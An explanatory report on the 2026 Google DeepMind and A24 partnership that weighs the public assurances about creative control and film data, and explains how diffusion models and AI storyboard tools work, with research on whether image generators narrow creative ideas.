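# What Google and A24 promised about creative control and film data in their 2026 AI partnership

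## What did Google and A24 agree to in June 2026?

On 22 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and A24, an American film studio, announced a research partnership to develop AI tools for filmmakers. Google also bought a stake in A24, for about $75 million according to the Wall Street Journal. It was Google's first investment in a film studio.

The news angered many film fans, and people on both sides of the deal gave assurances that filmmakers would keep creative control, that the tools would serve tasks such as storyboarding (planning a scene in drawings before the shoot), and that Google would get no access to A24's films. The companies have not published the contract, so the public knows its terms only from a short post on Google's blog, a few statements by named executives, and anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

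### The parties

Daniel Katz, David Fenkel and John Hodges founded A24 in New York in August 2012, according to *A24 careers*, a company profile on the recruitment site Wellfound. It began as a distributor, acquiring and releasing films, and later produced its own films and television. Its titles include *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, *Civil War*, *Marty Supreme* and the 2026 horror film *Backrooms*, which Kay (2026) called a $300 million global smash in *Google strikes AI partnership with A24*. Unusually for a studio, A24 has its own following. In *Google is investing $75 million in A24*, Cabili (2026) cited survey data supplied by A24 in which more than half of moviegoers considered themselves fans of the studio.

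Google DeepMind develops Google's general-purpose Gemini models, video generators such as the Veo series, and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The assurance about film data matters so much because the laboratory that will work with A24's filmmakers also trains Google's commercial models.

A24 Labs handles A24's side of the work. A24's job advertisement *UI/UX Developer Styling Genius* describes it as "a technology startup within A24 Films". Scott Belsky, an A24 partner who joined from the software company Adobe in 2025, leads its team of about 20 people. Cabili, relaying the Wall Street Journal's report, wrote that A24 and DeepMind were in talks before Belsky arrived. Before the deal, A24 Labs planned to let filmmakers debate a character's psychology with a large language model (the kind of AI that writes text) and preview characters, costumes and scenes before shooting,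 according to The Daily Dot's summary of an article in The New Yorker.

### The terms of the partnership

In its announcement, Google described a research and development collaboration "spanning multiple projects over time" but named no project or film. It said the goals, technical outputs and creative milestones "will evolve over time", so it made no public commitment to deliver anything in particular. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and A24 team up on AI filmmaking research* called the announcement vague and noted that there were no concrete products or results yet.

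Cabili and TheWrap both reported that the agreement runs for several years, is non-exclusive, and covers tools for distributing films as well as making them. A24 can therefore use other companies' AI tools, as The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* pointed out. Google can presumably work with other film companies too. It already gives its filmmaking tools to other artists, among them the director Darren Aronofsky's venture Primordial Soup, according to Lee's Los Angeles Times story, also titled *Google invests $75 million in A24*. Nothing on record would stop Google from putting what it learns at A24 into products that it sells to everyone. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a statement that the collaboration would help "build new AI features". The word "features" sounds more like additions to Google's existing products than private tools for one studio, but that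 is an inference from one word, and neither company has said who will be able to use the results.

The only project anyone has described is a storyboard tool. Cabili said it was under way at A24 Labs but did not say whether DeepMind's researchers or models were involved, so it is unclear how much of the work belongs to the partnership. In a social media post quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, Belsky wrote of the partnership, "These workflows are TBD".

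### What each side gets

A24 gets access to DeepMind's "research, infrastructure and global reach". *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24*, by Rooprai and Chmielewski of Reuters, attributes the phrase to an unnamed source. Kay, in the trade publication Screen, listed the same three items in the same order and also cited unnamed sources. The match suggests a common briefing, so the two reports probably count as one piece of evidence. Infrastructure most likely means the computers on which Google trains and runs its models, which a team of 20 could not build for itself. "Global reach" is less clear. It may refer to finding audiences, since Google owns YouTube and the partnership extends to distribution, but no reporter explained it.

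TheWrap described A24's side of the bargain differently, writing that the studio "will have access to DeepMind's data". This is probably loose wording. The sentence contrasts what A24 receives with the film library that Google does not, so "data" may simply mean research and technology. Literal access to DeepMind's data would be an unusual term, because AI companies guard their training data and a film studio would have little obvious use for it. It would also make the deal lopsided, since Google would share data with A24 and get none back. TheWrap named no source for the claim, and the Reuters and Screen version has somewhat better support, but nobody outside the companies can settle the point without the contract.

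Eli Collins, a vice president of product at DeepMind, wrote in Google's announcement that the collaboration provides "invaluable feedback and guidance from leading artists". A filmmaker who tries an unfinished tool shows its makers which suggestions are worth keeping, which need repair, and where the tool gets in the way of the work. An AI laboratory cannot easily get this feedback from the general public, because most people who use video generators have never had to make one shot cut smoothly to the next. Google may also gain in reputation. The Next Web wrote that the deal's strategic value lies in making DeepMind the AI partner that filmmakers choose rather than resist, and few studios could help with that as much as A24.

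A24 says it entered the partnership to gain influence. Four days after the announcement, its spokesperson Sophia Shin told Wired that the studio wants "to dictate what tools get built for artists" (Gonzalez, 2026, *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*). "Dictate" is a strong word, because no one has disclosed that A24 has a veto over what Google builds.

### The size of the investment

Google confirmed that it had invested in A24 but did not disclose the amount. DeepMind did not comment on the figure to Reuters, and A24 did not comment to Screen. The Wall Street Journal first reported the sum of about $75 million, citing people familiar with the matter. Lee also got the figure from an unnamed source, and TheWrap reported that it had learned the same. Both Lee's source and TheWrap said the money was part of the strategic partnership, not a wider effort by A24 to raise money from investors.

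How much of A24 did this buy? The studio's last known valuation is $3.5 billion, from a funding round in 2024, and at that price the arithmetic is

$$\frac{\$75\ \text{million}}{\$3{,}500\ \text{million}} \approx 2.1\%.$$

This is only an illustration, because no one has reported the valuation at which Google invested. If A24 was worth $5 billion by June 2026, after the success of *Backrooms*, the same money bought a 1.5% stake. It would have bought 3% at the 2022 valuation of $2.5 billion. Google is a small shareholder under any of these assumptions.

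Even a small stake in A24 can come with a say in the company. In 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital put $75 million into a $250 million round, according to Clark's *What Thrive Capital’s A24 Investment Means for Hollywood and AI*. Its founder, Joshua Kushner, got a seat on A24's board, according to Celluloid Junkie. Two years earlier, a group of investors paid $225 million for less than 10% of the company, and the founder of the lead investor, Stripes, also joined the board, according to Hypebeast's *A24 Valued at $2.5 Billion USD Following $225 Million USD Equity Investment* (2022). An investment the size of Google's has therefore come with a board seat before, but Thrive was leading a funding round and Google was not, so the precedent is weak evidence of whether Google got one.

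The $75 million means much more to A24 than to Google. It would cover over two fifths of the budget of the studio's most expensive production so far, an adaptation of the video game *Elden Ring* budgeted at around $175 million. According to The Next Web, Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on capital investment in 2026. At that rate, it would spend $75 million in less than four hours. Google probably didn't invest mainly for the financial return.

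### What the companies have not disclosed

Several terms that would decide what the assurances are worth remain private:

- **The contract.** Neither company has released its text or a summary, so outsiders cannot check any reported term against it.
- **Board and voting rights.** No report gives Google a board seat, an observer or special votes, and none rules them out.
- **The price.** The valuation and the exact size of the stake are unknown.
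- **Ownership of the tools.** This includes any AI model that the two teams adapt together, the right to sell it, and the right to reuse what filmmakers contribute while testing it.
- **The films and filmmakers involved.** It is also unclear whether a director working with A24 can decline to take part.
- **The timetable.** "Multiyear" is the only indication of length, and nobody has said what would allow either side to leave early.

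These gaps remained as of early December 2026. There appears to have been no public announcement of a finished tool, a film that used one, or a change in the terms. Shin's statement of 26 June seems to be the last substantial public comment on the deal from either company. This silence is not surprising five months into a research partnership, and it is weak evidence of how well the work is going.

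### How an image or video model learns

The assurance about A24's films concerns what Google may use to train its models. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or video. Its behaviour depends on many internal settings, often billions, and training adjusts those settings using examples, which are called training data.

Most image generators learn by removing noise from pictures, a method known as diffusion. The training program takes a picture with a written description, such as "a woman in a red coat on an empty platform", and adds random visual noise, like the static on an old television. The model receives the noisy picture and the description and estimates the added noise. The program measures the error, usually as the squared difference between the real noise and the estimate, and adjusts the model's settings slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with an enormous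 number of pictures and different amounts of noise. To estimate the noise well, the model has to learn a great deal about how coats, platforms and lighting look. After training, the model can start from pure static and a new description and remove noise step by step until a new picture emerges. Video generators use much the same procedure on sequences of frames, so they also have to learn how things move.

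Developers train a model in stages. **Pretraining**, the first and by far the largest, uses very broad collections of images and video to give the model its general ability. **Fine-tuning** trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller, chosen set. A developer might fine-tune an image model on a few thousand storyboard panels so that it draws in loose pencil instead of producing glossy photographs, or on one production's costume designs so that a character looks the same in every panel. Developers can also train on preference data, which records which outputs a person chose, rejected or corrected. A filmmaker's feedback can therefore become training data even if the filmmaker never hands over a film.

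When a director uploads a sketch and asks a model for three variations, the request does not normally train the model. But the sketch is now on the operator's computers, and if the operator keeps it, it can be used for training later. Access to material is therefore separate from permission to train on it, and a company can have access without permission.

A studio's **library** is the stock of finished films and television series that it owns or controls. Celluloid Junkie put A24's library at 150 films and 50 television series in 2024, against more than 20,000 titles at the larger studio Lionsgate. At two hours a film, A24's 150 films would come to 300 hours, or about 26 million frames. That is very little compared with the collections developers use for pretraining, but far more than fine-tuning often requires. The films' consistent image quality would also make them attractive for fine-tuning.

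The word "library" normally covers finished films, not the scripts, storyboards, raw footage, rejected edits and notes produced while making them. Filmmakers handle this production material every day, and a tool for planning or editing a film can hardly work without some of it. The partnership can therefore leave A24's finished films untouched and still expose DeepMind's researchers to material from unfinished ones.

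## Who promised what, and in which words?

Executives at both companies said on the record that filmmakers would help shape the new tools. Nobody at either company appears to have said on the record that Google would get no access to A24's films, though journalists reported this as a term of the deal without identifying a source. The promise that filmmakers would keep "full creative control" comes from an unnamed source, although one A24 executive said something similar.

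The table lists the main assurances. Most date from 22 June 2026, the day of the announcement. Two come from coverage of A24's later reply to angry fans, in mxdwn Movies' *A24 Gives Explanation For Research Partnership With Google's AI Unit* (2026) and Dark Horizons' *A24 Responds To Its AI Deal Backlash*. For statements made to the Wall Street Journal or Wired, the table names the outlet that relayed them.

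| Assurance | Exact words | Who said it | Where | Speaker named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmmakers will shape the tools | "shaped by the creators who use them" | Eli Collins, Google DeepMind | Google's post | Yes |
| The tools will serve artists' ideas | "helps enable their creative vision" | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Statement in Google's post, printed by TheWrap | Yes |
| The tools will preserve creative control | "better uses that preserve creative control" | Scott Belsky, A24 | The Journal, via Cabili | Yes |
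| The tools will differ from prompted generation | "won't look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" | Scott Belsky, A24 | The Journal, via Cabili | Yes |
| Filmmakers keep control | "filmmakers will retain full creative control" | "a source familiar with the matter" | Reuters (Rooprai and Chmielewski) | No |
| The deal is not about rights or training | "not an intellectual property or data-training deal" | The same source | Reuters (Rooprai and Chmielewski) | No |
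| Google gets no access to the library | "does not give Google access to the movie studio's library" | Nobody; reported as a term of the deal | TheWrap | No |
| Google gets no access to other data | "along with the rest of its content data" | Nobody; reported as a term of the deal | Cabili | No |
| Filmmakers need not use the tools | "no directive for filmmakers to use the AI tools" | Nobody | mxdwn Movies | No |
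| The work is mostly off screen | "pain points in workflows behind the scenes" | Sophia Shin, A24 | Wired, via Dark Horizons | Yes |

### Google's own words

Collins wrote Google's post, according to Kay. Its firmest claim is that the partnership "ensures" that the "tools of the future are shaped by the creators who use them". In the next paragraph, Collins wrote more weakly that A24 and its filmmakers "can help shape new technology in service of their vision", which could mean they have a great deal of influence over the tools or hardly any. Both statements are about how Google designs the tools, and they leave open who decides what goes into a film. A director could spend months advising DeepMind and then have a producer insist on using the resulting tool.

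Hassabis's statement begins with the belief that developers should work directly with artists, and ends by describing AI features for storytelling with the phrase "helps enable their creative vision". This describes the features' purpose, and it is hard to say what Google would have to do to break it. Collins also told the press that "breakthroughs happen when you get technology into the hands of the best minds", which is a view about how research succeeds rather than a promise to filmmakers.

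The word "control" does not appear in the post or in either executive's statement. Google did not mention A24's library, its data or the training of AI models. It said that the project's goals and outputs "will evolve over time", but set no limit on how far. Including A24's films in the project next year would therefore not contradict anything Google has published.

Companies rarely list contract terms in a launch post, so the omission is not evidence that Google wants the films. Still, Google could have addressed the most obvious worry about an AI laboratory investing in a film studio with one sentence.

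### What Belsky said, twice

Of the people named on A24's side, Belsky gave the fullest account. The Journal quoted him at some length, and *Indie Companies*, a story on film critic Emanuel Levy's website, relayed his argument that AI developers are wrong to sell their products as a way to make films cheaper and faster. According to The Next Web, he thinks they should be trying to make films better. Belsky told the Journal that he saw "better uses that preserve creative control" and that also encourage filmmakers to take risks.

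That remark is the closest any named person came to promising creative control. Belsky gave his opinion that such uses exist, which is weaker than committing to build nothing else. He also did not say whose control he meant. A director and the studio that pays for the film can disagree about the final edit, and a tool that preserves the studio's control may not preserve the director's.

In his other, more specific remark, he said that the new tools "won't look anything like the prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable. Prompted generation means making images or video from a written instruction, with the model supplying everything the instruction leaves out. Of all the named assurances, this one would be the easiest to check against a finished product.

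Belsky's remark is loosely worded and, taken literally, covers only what the tools look like. A developer could replace the text box with a sketchpad, run the same kind of model underneath, and still say that the result looks nothing like a prompt. Cabili paraphrased the remark more broadly, as ruling out whatever sort of AI tool has unsettled filmmakers. That would be a much bigger promise than Belsky's quoted words support, because many filmmakers are uneasy about things unrelated to prompts, such as how AI companies got their training data.

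The same day, in the social media post quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, Belsky wrote that "These workflows are TBD" (to be determined). This is compatible with the remark to the Journal, since people often know what they don't want to build before they know what they do want, and A24 Labs already had its storyboard project. But if the workflows were undecided on 22 June, the remark was a statement of Belsky's intent about tools that mostly did not exist yet, and it can't establish what several years of joint research will produce.

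### Where "full creative control" came from

The strongest wording on control comes from Reuters. Rooprai and Chmielewski reported that a "source familiar with the matter" said A24 would take an active part in developing workflows while filmmakers kept full creative control. They did not say whether the source worked for A24, Google or neither. This matters because A24 signs contracts with its directors and can promise them control over their films, while Google has no such contracts and could only promise not to interfere.

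On the same day, Kay published a very similar phrase with a different meaning, writing that "it is understood" that A24 "retains full creative control of its own growth". In the trade press, "it is understood" usually introduces something that a reporter has been told privately. In Kay's version, the studio controls its own growth, and the phrase does not mention directors or their films. The two reports probably share a briefing, so one of the reporters may have garbled the phrase. There is no way to tell which version is closer to the original, but the Reuters version is more natural English, which counts slightly in its favor.

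Later reports worded the promise differently. nss magazine's *The production company A24 has entered into a partnership with Google DeepMind*, which draws on The Hollywood Reporter, refers to the full creative control "of human authors". Shopifreaks' *A24 defends its Google DeepMind AI partnership after fan backlash* (2026) reports that A24 itself said the studio and its filmmakers both keep full control. If A24 did say this, the assurance comes from the company, though still not from a named person. But Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, was summarizing other outlets' coverage and did not quote A24. It may have attributed to the studio what an anonymous source told Reuters six days earlier.

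The same Reuters source denied that this was an intellectual property or data-training deal. An intellectual property deal would presumably license a studio's characters or films, as Disney did with its characters in its short-lived agreement with OpenAI. A data-training deal would supply material for training AI models. The source was describing the type of agreement, and Rooprai and Chmielewski did not report any specific restriction the agreement places on Google.

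### Four versions of the data assurance

The claim that Google gets no access to the films comes from press reports of the deal's terms, which do not name any A24 or Google executive as the source. TheWrap stated the claim as a fact about the deal and said it had asked both companies for further comment. A24 did not comment to Kay.

Those reports are less independent than they appear. Cabili was summarizing the Journal. Den of Geek's *Google and A24’s AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well* credited its wording to the trade paper Variety, and the same sentence appears word for word in *Indie Companies*. The reports also differed in how certain they sounded. ScreenHub's *A24 and Google have partnered to develop AI filmmaking tools*, which cites the Journal, introduced the claim with "It's believed". nss magazine wrote that the agreement "explicitly excludes" access, which suggests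 direct knowledge of its terms. Neither article gives evidence that the other lacks.

Even so, the core of the claim is probably true. The Journal had both Belsky and Collins on the record, so its reporters could easily have checked the terms with either company. A mistake on this point would have embarrassed A24 and been easy to correct, and neither company appears to have corrected it. Exactly what the contract excludes remains uncertain, because the versions in circulation differ in meaning.

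| Version | Reported by | Material covered | What it would stop Google from doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the library | TheWrap | Finished films and series | Getting them from A24 under this deal |
| No access to the library or data | Cabili, *Indie Companies* | Finished films and series, plus "data" that nobody defines | Getting any of it from A24 under this deal |
| Not a data-training deal | Rooprai and Chmielewski | None specified | Nothing specified |
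| Google cannot train on the catalogue | The Next Web | Finished films and series | Training on them, wherever the copies came from |

The first version covers the least, because production material normally falls outside a library.

The second version adds "data", so the promise's scope depends on what that word includes. In Variety's wording, the deal gives Google no access to "A24's content library or its data". "Its" could refer to A24 or to the library. If it refers to the library, the phrase adds little beyond material such as subtitles and cast lists. If it refers to A24, the phrase could cover everything from unfinished films to box-office figures. Cabili wrote of "content data", which isn't a standard term and seems to fall between the two. mxdwn Movies wrote "the studio's data", which takes "its" to mean A24's. No Film School's *What A24's New AI Partnership With Google Could Mean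 for Filmmakers* went further and excluded "any of its data".

The No Film School version is hard to take literally. Collins wrote that Google expects "invaluable feedback and guidance" from the artists it works with, and once DeepMind writes that feedback down, it has data from A24's filmmakers. Either the contract makes an exception for such material or its exclusion is narrower than "any". The widest wording in the press may therefore not be the wording in the contract.

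The third version does not name any material or forbid any act. A research agreement can have a purpose unrelated to training and still let a company train on material it collects along the way. The denial makes it less likely that A24 sold Google a package of films, but it does not settle the terms for smaller amounts of material.

Only The Next Web's version limits what Google may do with films, rather than what A24 will hand over, and it has the least support. The Next Web reported that Google gets no access to A24's "existing" library or its content data. It then described the agreement as multiyear and nonexclusive, "meaning" that A24 is free to use other companies' tools and that "Google cannot train models on the studio's catalogue". A nonexclusive agreement does leave A24 free to use other tools, but whether an agreement is exclusive has no bearing on what anyone may train on.

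The lack of access does not establish The Next Web's conclusion, because it only rules out training on copies that A24 supplies through this deal. A24's films have been in cinemas, on disc and on streaming services for years, and a clause about what A24 provides would not by itself cover copies from anywhere else. The Next Web named no source for its conclusion, so the conclusion is best treated as the writer's inference.

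The word "existing" in the same article could also leave out films that A24 finishes during the partnership. The other outlets that reported the lack of access did not use the word, and it may be only the writer's choice. But in a contract that runs for several years, it would matter whether "library" means the films A24 owned in June 2026 or whatever it owns at any given time.

### Shin's statement

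On 26 June, after four days of complaints from fans, A24 spokesperson Sophia Shin responded in a statement to Wired that other outlets reprinted in part. Gonzalez quoted Shin as saying that A24 has "an active hand in shaping new tools and workflows". She said the partnership exists because A24 wants to decide which tools get built and wants artists to "have a voice in shaping them". She added, "We'd rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines."

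Parts of this follow Google's post closely. Collins had written that the two teams would work "side-by-side to test, iterate and build", and Shin said they were working side by side "to learn, iterate, and build". The "active hand" also resembles the "active role" that the unnamed source described to Reuters. The companies probably agreed on shared wording before the announcement, and the Reuters source may well have been using it. If so, the anonymous assurances were closer to an official position than they look, but this is a guess based on a few similar phrases.

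Dark Horizons printed a part of the statement that Gonzalez left out, in which Shin said that A24 does not "necessarily love any of the current AI outputs onscreen in Hollywood". She said of technology for making such images, "I don't even know if ultimately we'd create tech on that front." She described the partnership as being about learning and fixing problems behind the scenes "more than anything else".

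This is more cautious than what Belsky told the Journal. He said what the tools would not look like, while Shin said she did not know whether A24 would end up making tools for on-screen images. Neither ruled such tools out. The phrase "more than anything else" also allows for other purposes.

In the passages that Gonzalez, mxdwn Movies and Dark Horizons printed, Shin did not mention A24's library, its data or the training of models, and she did not use the phrase "creative control". Alongside her statement, mxdwn Movies reported that Google gets no access to the studio's data or library and that filmmakers are under no directive to use the tools, but it attributed neither point to her or anyone else. If the second point is accurate, A24 was not ordering anyone to use the tools in June, but that does not give directors a right to refuse them.

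In the published passages, Shin did not say that the library was off-limits, although this was A24's best opportunity to have a named person make that claim. She may have had no reason to bring up data, since the fans were mainly angry that A24 was working with an AI company at all, and the press had already reported the restriction.

She may have come closer to it elsewhere in her remarks to Wired. Shopifreaks reported that Shin "stressed there are no plans to turn A24's existing IP into GenAI tools", where "IP" means intellectual property, such as films and characters. That is a paraphrase, and the other outlets did not print her exact words. If it is accurate, it is the only assurance about A24's films from a named person. It would cover only A24's plans in June 2026 for products made from its films, and would not address whether DeepMind's researchers may see the films or train a model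 on them.

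## How does an AI storyboard tool work, and where does the filmmaker decide?

An AI storyboard tool turns a script into a sequence of pictures, usually by writing a description of each shot and passing it to an image model. The filmmaker decides whatever they specify beforehand or correct afterwards, and the software fills in the rest. Neither company has published how A24's tool works, so the best guide is similar tools that their developers have described in detail.

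### What is known about A24's tool

A storyboard lets filmmakers see a scene before paying to shoot it. Directors use it to show the cinematographer, designers and actors what each shot should contain, according to *CineVision* (2025), a paper by Wei, Wu and colleagues on an AI storyboard tool. If a panel shows that an open refrigerator door hides an actor's face, the director can fix the problem with a new drawing instead of holding up the crew during the shoot.

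TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood* (2026) reported that A24 Labs was building an application dedicated to AI-generated storyboards. The article describes spotting logistical problems before a shoot as a general use of storyboards, not as a feature of this application. Nobody has reported which image model the application uses, whether a filmmaker can draw in it, or whether its panels look like pencil sketches or film stills.

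At a San Diego Comic-Con panel for the A24 film *Onslaught* in July 2026, someone asked the director and cast what they thought of the studio's AI storyboards. The director, Adam Wingard, declined to elaborate and the actors added nothing, according to mxdwn Movies' *Adam Wingard Shuts Down A24’s AI Storyboard Question During ‘Onslaught’ SDCC Panel* (2026). Their response doesn't show whether *Onslaught* used the tool.

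### From script to panels

The process usually starts with a language model reading the script, dividing it into shots and writing a description of each one. In *DramaDirector* (2026), a system for generating short dramas, the language model also fills in the shot scale, camera angle and camera movement, such as a medium close-up at eye level with a static camera. The model therefore makes choices that a director and cinematographer would normally make together, and it does so before any image exists.

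Developers can also build their own taste into this step. *ViMax* (2026), another video system, includes instructions to use two-shots, which show both characters, or over-the-shoulder angles. These are the standard ways to film a conversation, and a director known for unusual framing might want neither. *VideoMemory* (2026) instead instructs its language model to leave style, composition and camera out of the prompts it writes, which presumably leaves those choices to the models that make the pictures.

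An image model then draws each shot from its description. If the tool runs the model four times, starting from different random static each time, it gets four versions of the shot, with different faces, furniture and positions. The user picks one, asks for changes, and reorders the panels until the scene works.

Software can also choose the frames. *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a storyboard system, developed at Google and the University of Maryland, that generates several candidates for each shot, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score measures how well a frame matches its description and how consistent its characters, background and props are with earlier frames. It doesn't measure whether a frame is tense, funny or strange, so a dull frame can outscore a striking one in which a character wears the wrong coat. There is no sign that CANVAS is connected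 to A24, but it shows how little input a storyboard tool needs from a filmmaker once the script exists.

### How extra inputs steer the picture

A description such as "a worried woman at a kitchen table" fits an enormous number of pictures. Extra inputs reduce that number. At each step of noise removal, the model estimates the remaining noise as

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, c),$$

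where $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ is the amount of noise left, $\theta$ stands for the model's internal settings, and $c$ is everything the user has supplied. Engineers call $c$ the conditioning. If $c$ contains only text, the model falls back on whatever usually accompanied such words in its training data. Each further input in $c$ rules out some of those pictures.

A **depth map** is a gray picture in which the brightness of each point shows its distance from the camera. To make a model follow one, developers commonly train an additional network on many pictures paired with their depth maps, leaving the original model's settings unchanged. The additional network feeds signals into the original model at every step. Because each training picture matches its map, the combined system learns to place near and far surfaces where the map puts them. ControlNet, the best-known method of this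 type, also works with outlines, rough sketches and stick figures that mark a pose. These inputs set the layout but not the look of the surfaces. For example, a depth map can put a table in the foreground, but the model still determines whether the table is oak or steel.

A user can describe a **camera position** in words, such as "low angle", but the model follows them loosely. For more exact control, the user can build a rough 3D kitchen, place a virtual camera in it, and give the image model a depth map of the camera's view. *StoryBlender* (2026) makes the storyboard itself an editable 3D scene, so moving the camera doesn't change the room.

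When a filmmaker supplies a **reference picture** of a character, the program turns it into lists of numbers that describe its parts, and the model uses those numbers while it removes noise. The model can then carry over a face or a coat, but it has to invent whatever the picture doesn't show, such as the back of the head.

In Wei and colleagues' tool, the director instead uses menus to select the setting, the time of day, the direction and hardness of the light, and details of faces and costumes. The developers decided how much weight each category gets. For compositions, the tool searches a database of existing films for frames that suit the script, and the director picks a group of them to alter. The developers fine-tuned their image model on only 2,000 pictures from the same database to teach it about characters and costumes.

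The finished panels don't specify focal length or camera height, so cinematographers must work these out by hand. A panel can therefore look as if someone chose the lens carefully, even though no one did.

### Why characters change between panels

An image model has no information about the last panel unless the tool supplies it. If the model is asked 30 times for "a dark-haired woman in her thirties", it can draw 30 different women who all fit the description. A tool can give the model each finished frame as a reference for the next, but Mondal and colleagues point out that inconsistencies then accumulate over a long sequence. If a sleeve gets slightly shorter in one panel, the model uses the shorter sleeve as its reference for the next.

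Another difficulty is that the plot requires some things to change. In Mondal and colleagues' example, a woman named Lena wears a blue dress in a museum, changes into a security jacket, and later wears the dress again, after a thief has taken a golden artifact from its case. A single reference picture of Lena would be wrong for part of the story. CANVAS first plans each character's outfit, the location and the state of each important object for every shot. It then stores pictures of the characters and rooms as it generates them and retrieves the right ones for each new shot.

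This helped CANVAS beat the best rival system by 21.6% on background continuity, 9.6% on characters and 7.6% on props, although its own developers designed the measure. *DreamShot* (2026) reported that its system kept characters and scenes stable even in very long storyboards, but based this partly on examples its developers selected.

*DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI short-drama production from the technology company Tencent, scored finished dramas on a five-point scale where 3.0 counts as usable. A drama made with the top-ranked text, image and video models from each stage scored 3.30, and the score reached 3.70 with a later version of the video model. A program gave these scores, which cover picture quality and camera work as well as consistency, so they are only indirect evidence of how consistent the characters were.

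### A kitchen scene in 30 shots

Consider an invented scene. Mara is cooking in her late mother's kitchen when her brother Tom arrives and tells her he has sold the house. The director wants 30 shots and asks for four candidates for each, so the tool produces $30 \times 4 = 120$ frames. The director keeps 30 and rejects 90. (The rejected frames are also a record of the director's taste, which matters for the assurance about data.)

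The director's share of the work depends on what they put in before those frames appear.

| Decision | How the director can make it | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Number and order of shots | Write the shot list or rearrange the panels | A language model divides up the script |
| Framing and camera height | Draw a sketch or place a virtual camera | The software picks an angle, probably a conventional one |
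| Lens | Set the focal length of a virtual camera | The picture has a plausible perspective but no actual lens |
| Light | Choose its direction, hardness and time of day | The kitchen gets whatever light is common in similar training pictures |
| Staging | Mark positions with a sketch, depth map or pose figures | Mara and Tom stand wherever the model puts them |
| Faces and clothes | Supply reference pictures | The model invents people who fit the description |
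| Final panel | Pick, edit or reject frames | The tool keeps the frame with the highest score |

Staging is the easiest of these to overlook, because a script rarely specifies it. In *aivs*, an account of building an AI video studio, Arrow (2026) gives the example of a man who emerges from behind a car's engine to deliver a joke. Somebody has to decide where he stands and whether the camera can see him. Arrow warns that leaving this to the video model can produce a man who walks through the car. In the kitchen scene, a similar error would have Tom deliver his news from the far side of a wall. A director would catch that at once, but might not notice that the model had put Tom near the door in every panel, which makes him look ready to leave.

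Four candidates per shot sounds like plenty of choice, but the director spends part of it on catching mistakes. Suppose each frame must get five things right: Mara's face, Tom's face, her apron, the layout of the room, and the pot on the stove. If the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, the chance that a frame is right in every respect is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The chance that all four candidates contain a mistake is then $0.67^4 \approx 0.20$, and the chance that exactly one is correct is about 0.40. Of the 30 shots, about six would have no correct frame, twelve would have one, and twelve would have at least two for the director to choose between. These percentages are made up, and real errors are not independent, since candidates based on the same reference pictures tend to share mistakes. But the less reliable the model is, the more of a director's choices go toward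 fixing mistakes.

### Do image generators widen or narrow ideas?

Even 120 correct frames would be of limited use if they all looked alike. Design researchers use "fixation" to mean getting stuck on a small set of early ideas, and several have asked whether image generators make it worse.

*Inkspire* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which people devised concepts for a chatbot's avatar. Those who used a text-to-image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used an image search engine or worked without help. *FocusGen* (2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers are not separate evidence. The polish of the images may be the reason, since older design research cited in *Inkspire* found that highly finished pictures cause more fixation than rough sketches. This would be a good reason for A24 to make its panels look rough. A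 photographic panel of Mara's kitchen includes wallpaper and a color scheme that nobody asked for, and people may start treating them as settled.

The interface also seems to matter. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025), 24 people created poster images with both ChatGPT and HAICo, a system the researchers built. ChatGPT produces a finished image right away. HAICo first shows a grid of ideas from distant subjects such as mythology and internet culture, and makes an image only when the user chooses one. People made significantly more novel and diverse images with HAICo. This suggests that a generator need not narrow people's ideas if it offers alternatives before making a picture, though the researchers were testing their own system and a poster is much simpler than a film scene.

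Asking for more output can also help. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas written by people and by language models. The AI ideas were seven times more likely to be in the top tenth of products people were willing to buy, but they were also more alike. As the models generated more ideas, they covered steadily more of the range of human ideas, and this growth showed no sign of leveling off at 1,000 ideas, although the models consistently struggled to produce some kinds of idea. The study used only text, so it is only a rough guide to images. If the same holds for storyboards, four candidates from one description are far too few to show a director the range of possibilities, and changing the description would help more than asking for a fifth candidate.

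There is less evidence from filmmakers themselves. *Map2Video* (2025) includes a survey of 34 filmmakers who use AI video tools. Their main reasons included "creative exploration", faster turnaround, and the chance to see ideas that would be too expensive or impossible to shoot. The paper also reports that they had difficulty making the results match their intentions. The respondents came from online AI filmmaking communities, so the survey probably missed people who had tried the tools and given up.

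A text box that returns finished pictures probably narrows the ideas of people who start without a clear one. An experienced director who already has a shot in mind is at less risk. Wen and colleagues accept that prompting and inspecting the results may work reasonably well for someone who has a clear vision and can describe it very specifically.

### Scorsese's storyboards

Martin Scorsese is a clear example of such a director. On 2 June 2026, three weeks before the A24 deal, the public learned that he was advising Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Blistein, citing the New York Times in *Absolute Cinema?*, writes that Scorsese had become an adviser and partner the year before.

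In a statement on Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema* page, Scorsese said that he has made his own storyboards for 70 years and that communicating what he sees in his head has always been a problem. He had recently tried FLUX on a scene and found it "creatively freeing" to visualize the storyboard and share it immediately. He wanted to give the results to his production designer, art designer and cinematographer "for them to build on". By his account, he imagines the picture first and then uses the model to help show it to others.

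It is less clear how much Scorsese used the tool. According to the headline of Blistein's article, he is using AI to storyboard his next movie, but the statement mentions only a test on a scene and does not name a film. Jezebel's *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding* (2026) found no apparent plan to use the tool beyond storyboarding. The promotional video shows company representatives demonstrating the FLUX.2 model with him, according to No Film School's *Martin Scorsese Embraces AI?*, so he may have had expert help. Without the prompts, any sketches and the rejected frames, outsiders can't tell which details of the panels he chose and which the model filled in by default.

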